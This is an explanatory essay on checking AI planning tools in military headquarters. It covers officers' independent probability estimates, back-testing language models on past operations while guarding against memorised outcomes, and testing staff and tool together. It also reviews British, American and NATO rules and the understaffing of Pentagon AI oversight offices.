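Before anyone writes the summary, each officer writes down the chance that the enemy can counterattack on the day of the attack, and they all reveal their numbers at the same time. Epstein describes this as an established practice in professional wargames, where organisers take the median in groups of fewer than about twenty and record the spread. Writing down a number before the colonel speaks makes a captain less likely to copy him.

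Five officers write 20, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The median is 70%, but the 20% deserves as much of the commander's attention. It comes from the intelligence chief, who points out that the photographs show tanker trucks but not whether they contain fuel. The tankers may be empty, since a battalion's supply officer would be unlikely to plead for more fuel if the depot held 600,000 litres.

He could be right, so the commander's page should give the median, his objection in his own words and under his name, and a way to settle the matter, such as a drone to watch whether the tankers leave the depot to fill vehicles. The commander can then take back his missiles, or keep the date and make it a decision point that depends on what the drone shows. He can't do either if the page gives only "enemy fuel state uncertain".

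A written record leaves out any doubts that people didn't voice. JSP 936 requires defence organisations to set a culture in which people of any rank feel safe discussing an AI system's problems, but a directive alone can't create that culture.

A staff with only two hours could skip the game and still make the other checks on one claim, if the sources are easy to find. In this case, the staff would have learned about the nine days of fuel but not the night attack.

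### Testing the tool itself

Those checks deal with one claim at a time. A headquarters that uses the same tool every day also needs to know how often the tool is wrong, which it can estimate by testing the tool on past operations. Testers give the tool only the intelligence that was available at the time, ask for an assessment and compare it with what happened.

A large language model tested on a past operation may already have read how the operation ended. If it predicts that American carriers will ambush the Japanese fleet near Midway, that is evidence only that its training text covered the battle. Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 past cases right, but it had already read the outcomes of 60 and got all of those right. It then got only 30 of the other 40 right, or 75%. That is the better estimate of how it will do on a new operation, whose outcome it can't have read.

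Removing the names of countries and places, as Li and colleagues did, helps, but a model may still match four carriers approaching an atoll in June to the Battle of Midway. Testers can check for this by changing a fact that decided the outcome. For example, they might state that the American carriers had stayed in Hawaii. If the model still predicts an ambush, it is probably drawing on accounts of the battle rather than on the scenario it was given.

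JSP 936 requires separate data for training a system, testing it during development and verifying it afterwards. It also calls for an independent team to do the verifying, where possible with data from a separate source. A ministry that rents a commercial model can't inspect its training data, so it can't be sure that a test based on published history meets this standard. Recent operations are less likely to be in that data, but a model released last month can be tested on only a few months of them.

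Unpublished exercises are probably the best test material. The organisers at a large training centre know exactly how much fuel the opposing force had each day, and no history book describes the exercise. Getting enough cases is difficult, however. If a tool gets 20 out of 20 right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a tool with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tool would need 299 correct answers in a row.

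The result also no longer holds once the supplier replaces the model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for American defence, calls for a written plan that covers a system's whole life, including a phase for maintaining assurance after it enters service. For a planning tool, the simplest way to maintain assurance may be for the headquarters to run the same unpublished cases on every new model.

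Even an accurate tool can do harm if its users can't tell when it is wrong. For example, one tool might err in 10% of its assessments but show its sources, so that the staff catches four out of five errors. Another might err in only 5% but hide its sources, so that the staff catches one in five. Uncaught errors would then remain in 2% of the first tool's assessments and 4% of the second's. A buyer who tested the tools without the staff would choose the second, even though it lets twice as many errors into the plan.

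Testers have to test the staff and the tool together. They could give a staff 20 assessments, five of which contain a planted mistake, and count how many of the five end up in the plan. A second staff would do the same work without the tool. Neither staff should know about the planted mistakes, since people who expect them will look harder than usual. JSP 936 has similar rules for training, which call for a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual ones that force people to revert to working without the AI, so that they learn how far to trust it.

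### What the rules require

The best-known American rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to the fuel assessment. The directive also doesn't define which model updates are "substantial" enough to require a new validation, as *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out.

The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, from 2021, apply to planning tools and stress oversight, verification and monitoring. But they are in a memo, not a department instruction, as the director of a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including tools for tactical decisions. Most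 had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

The Department of War (2026) set out its current AI strategy, which covers planning, in a memorandum of 9 January. The unclassified text contains no instruction to check what a model writes before acting on it. It calls for measures of how fast AI tools reach their users, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions, and for a benchmark of models' "objectivity", but not for a measure of how often a staff acts on a wrong answer. It also orders a budget review of exercises and experiments that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI". Wargames between human players might be at risk, depending on how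 officials read that phrase.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that Congress has set binding requirements of its own in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The strategy created a board that can waive any requirement not in a statute, so a duty to verify AI output would be safer in an act of Congress than in a Pentagon memo.

Britain's JSP 936 explicitly covers tools for developing courses of action and planning logistics, among other systems. It warns that believable but incorrect output from language models may lead to poor decisions. It exempts common office software when the resulting material carries little risk, though the user must still check the output. An officer who asked an office chatbot for the fuel estimate could hardly claim that exemption, because an attack depended on the answer.

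It is harder to tell how closely British staffs follow the directive. Its cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025) reports that by 2025 each major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer responsible for the directive. The second part, a toolkit for assessing risks, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*.

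NATO has Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence, and the British Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with them. In late 2024 the alliance's review board for data and AI was developing a standard for certifying that systems meet such principles. These principles are general enough to cover planning as well as weapons, but they don't specify which checks a staff should make.

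### The case for speed and the case for evaluators

The January strategy treats military AI as a race and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of public release, and it lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying that the department now treats barriers in testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks".

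The argument for this is reasonable. A staff that waits a year for a certified model works with worse answers in the meantime, and an enemy who adopts new models sooner may plan better. The strategy also relies on continuous field trials, with feedback "within days not years", and soldiers will use a tool in ways that laboratory testers did not foresee.

Feedback of that kind works well for faults that users notice, such as crashes. But an officer learns that a fuel estimate was wrong only if the division attacks and meets tanks that were supposed to be stranded. If the commander postpones the attack, or wins it for some other reason, the error never appears in the feedback.

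Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. But they argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. On 1 May it raised the number of AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned it no office or funding. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

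They argue that this will eventually slow adoption, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. That may be too hopeful, since studies of automation bias suggest that many users will trust such a model too much, which is worse for a plan. Kane and Chaudhry raise that danger too. They support it with rates of false answers from a 2025 benchmark, which are weaker than the argument itself because the models tested are now out of date.

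The offices that would do the evaluation are short of staff. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the vacancies, though officials had said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. In November the division's parent office became the Super Intelligence Office. The rules on responsible use stay the same under the new name, according to Marine Corps guidance reported in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the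 Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses whether the Pentagon's new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, which he expected to help save $300 million a year. By September the number was back up to 45. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), drawing on another GAO report, says that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the 92 programmes no longer overseen had finished testing or been cancelled. The office also lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though it gained new units for cyber and space.

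The office deals mainly with weapons, so even at full strength it might never have looked at a chatbot that writes fuel estimates. Its remaining staff told GAO that they now cover more programmes, often outside their fields. GAO concluded that weapons are more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a case of this, but an office with so few people is also less likely to find one.
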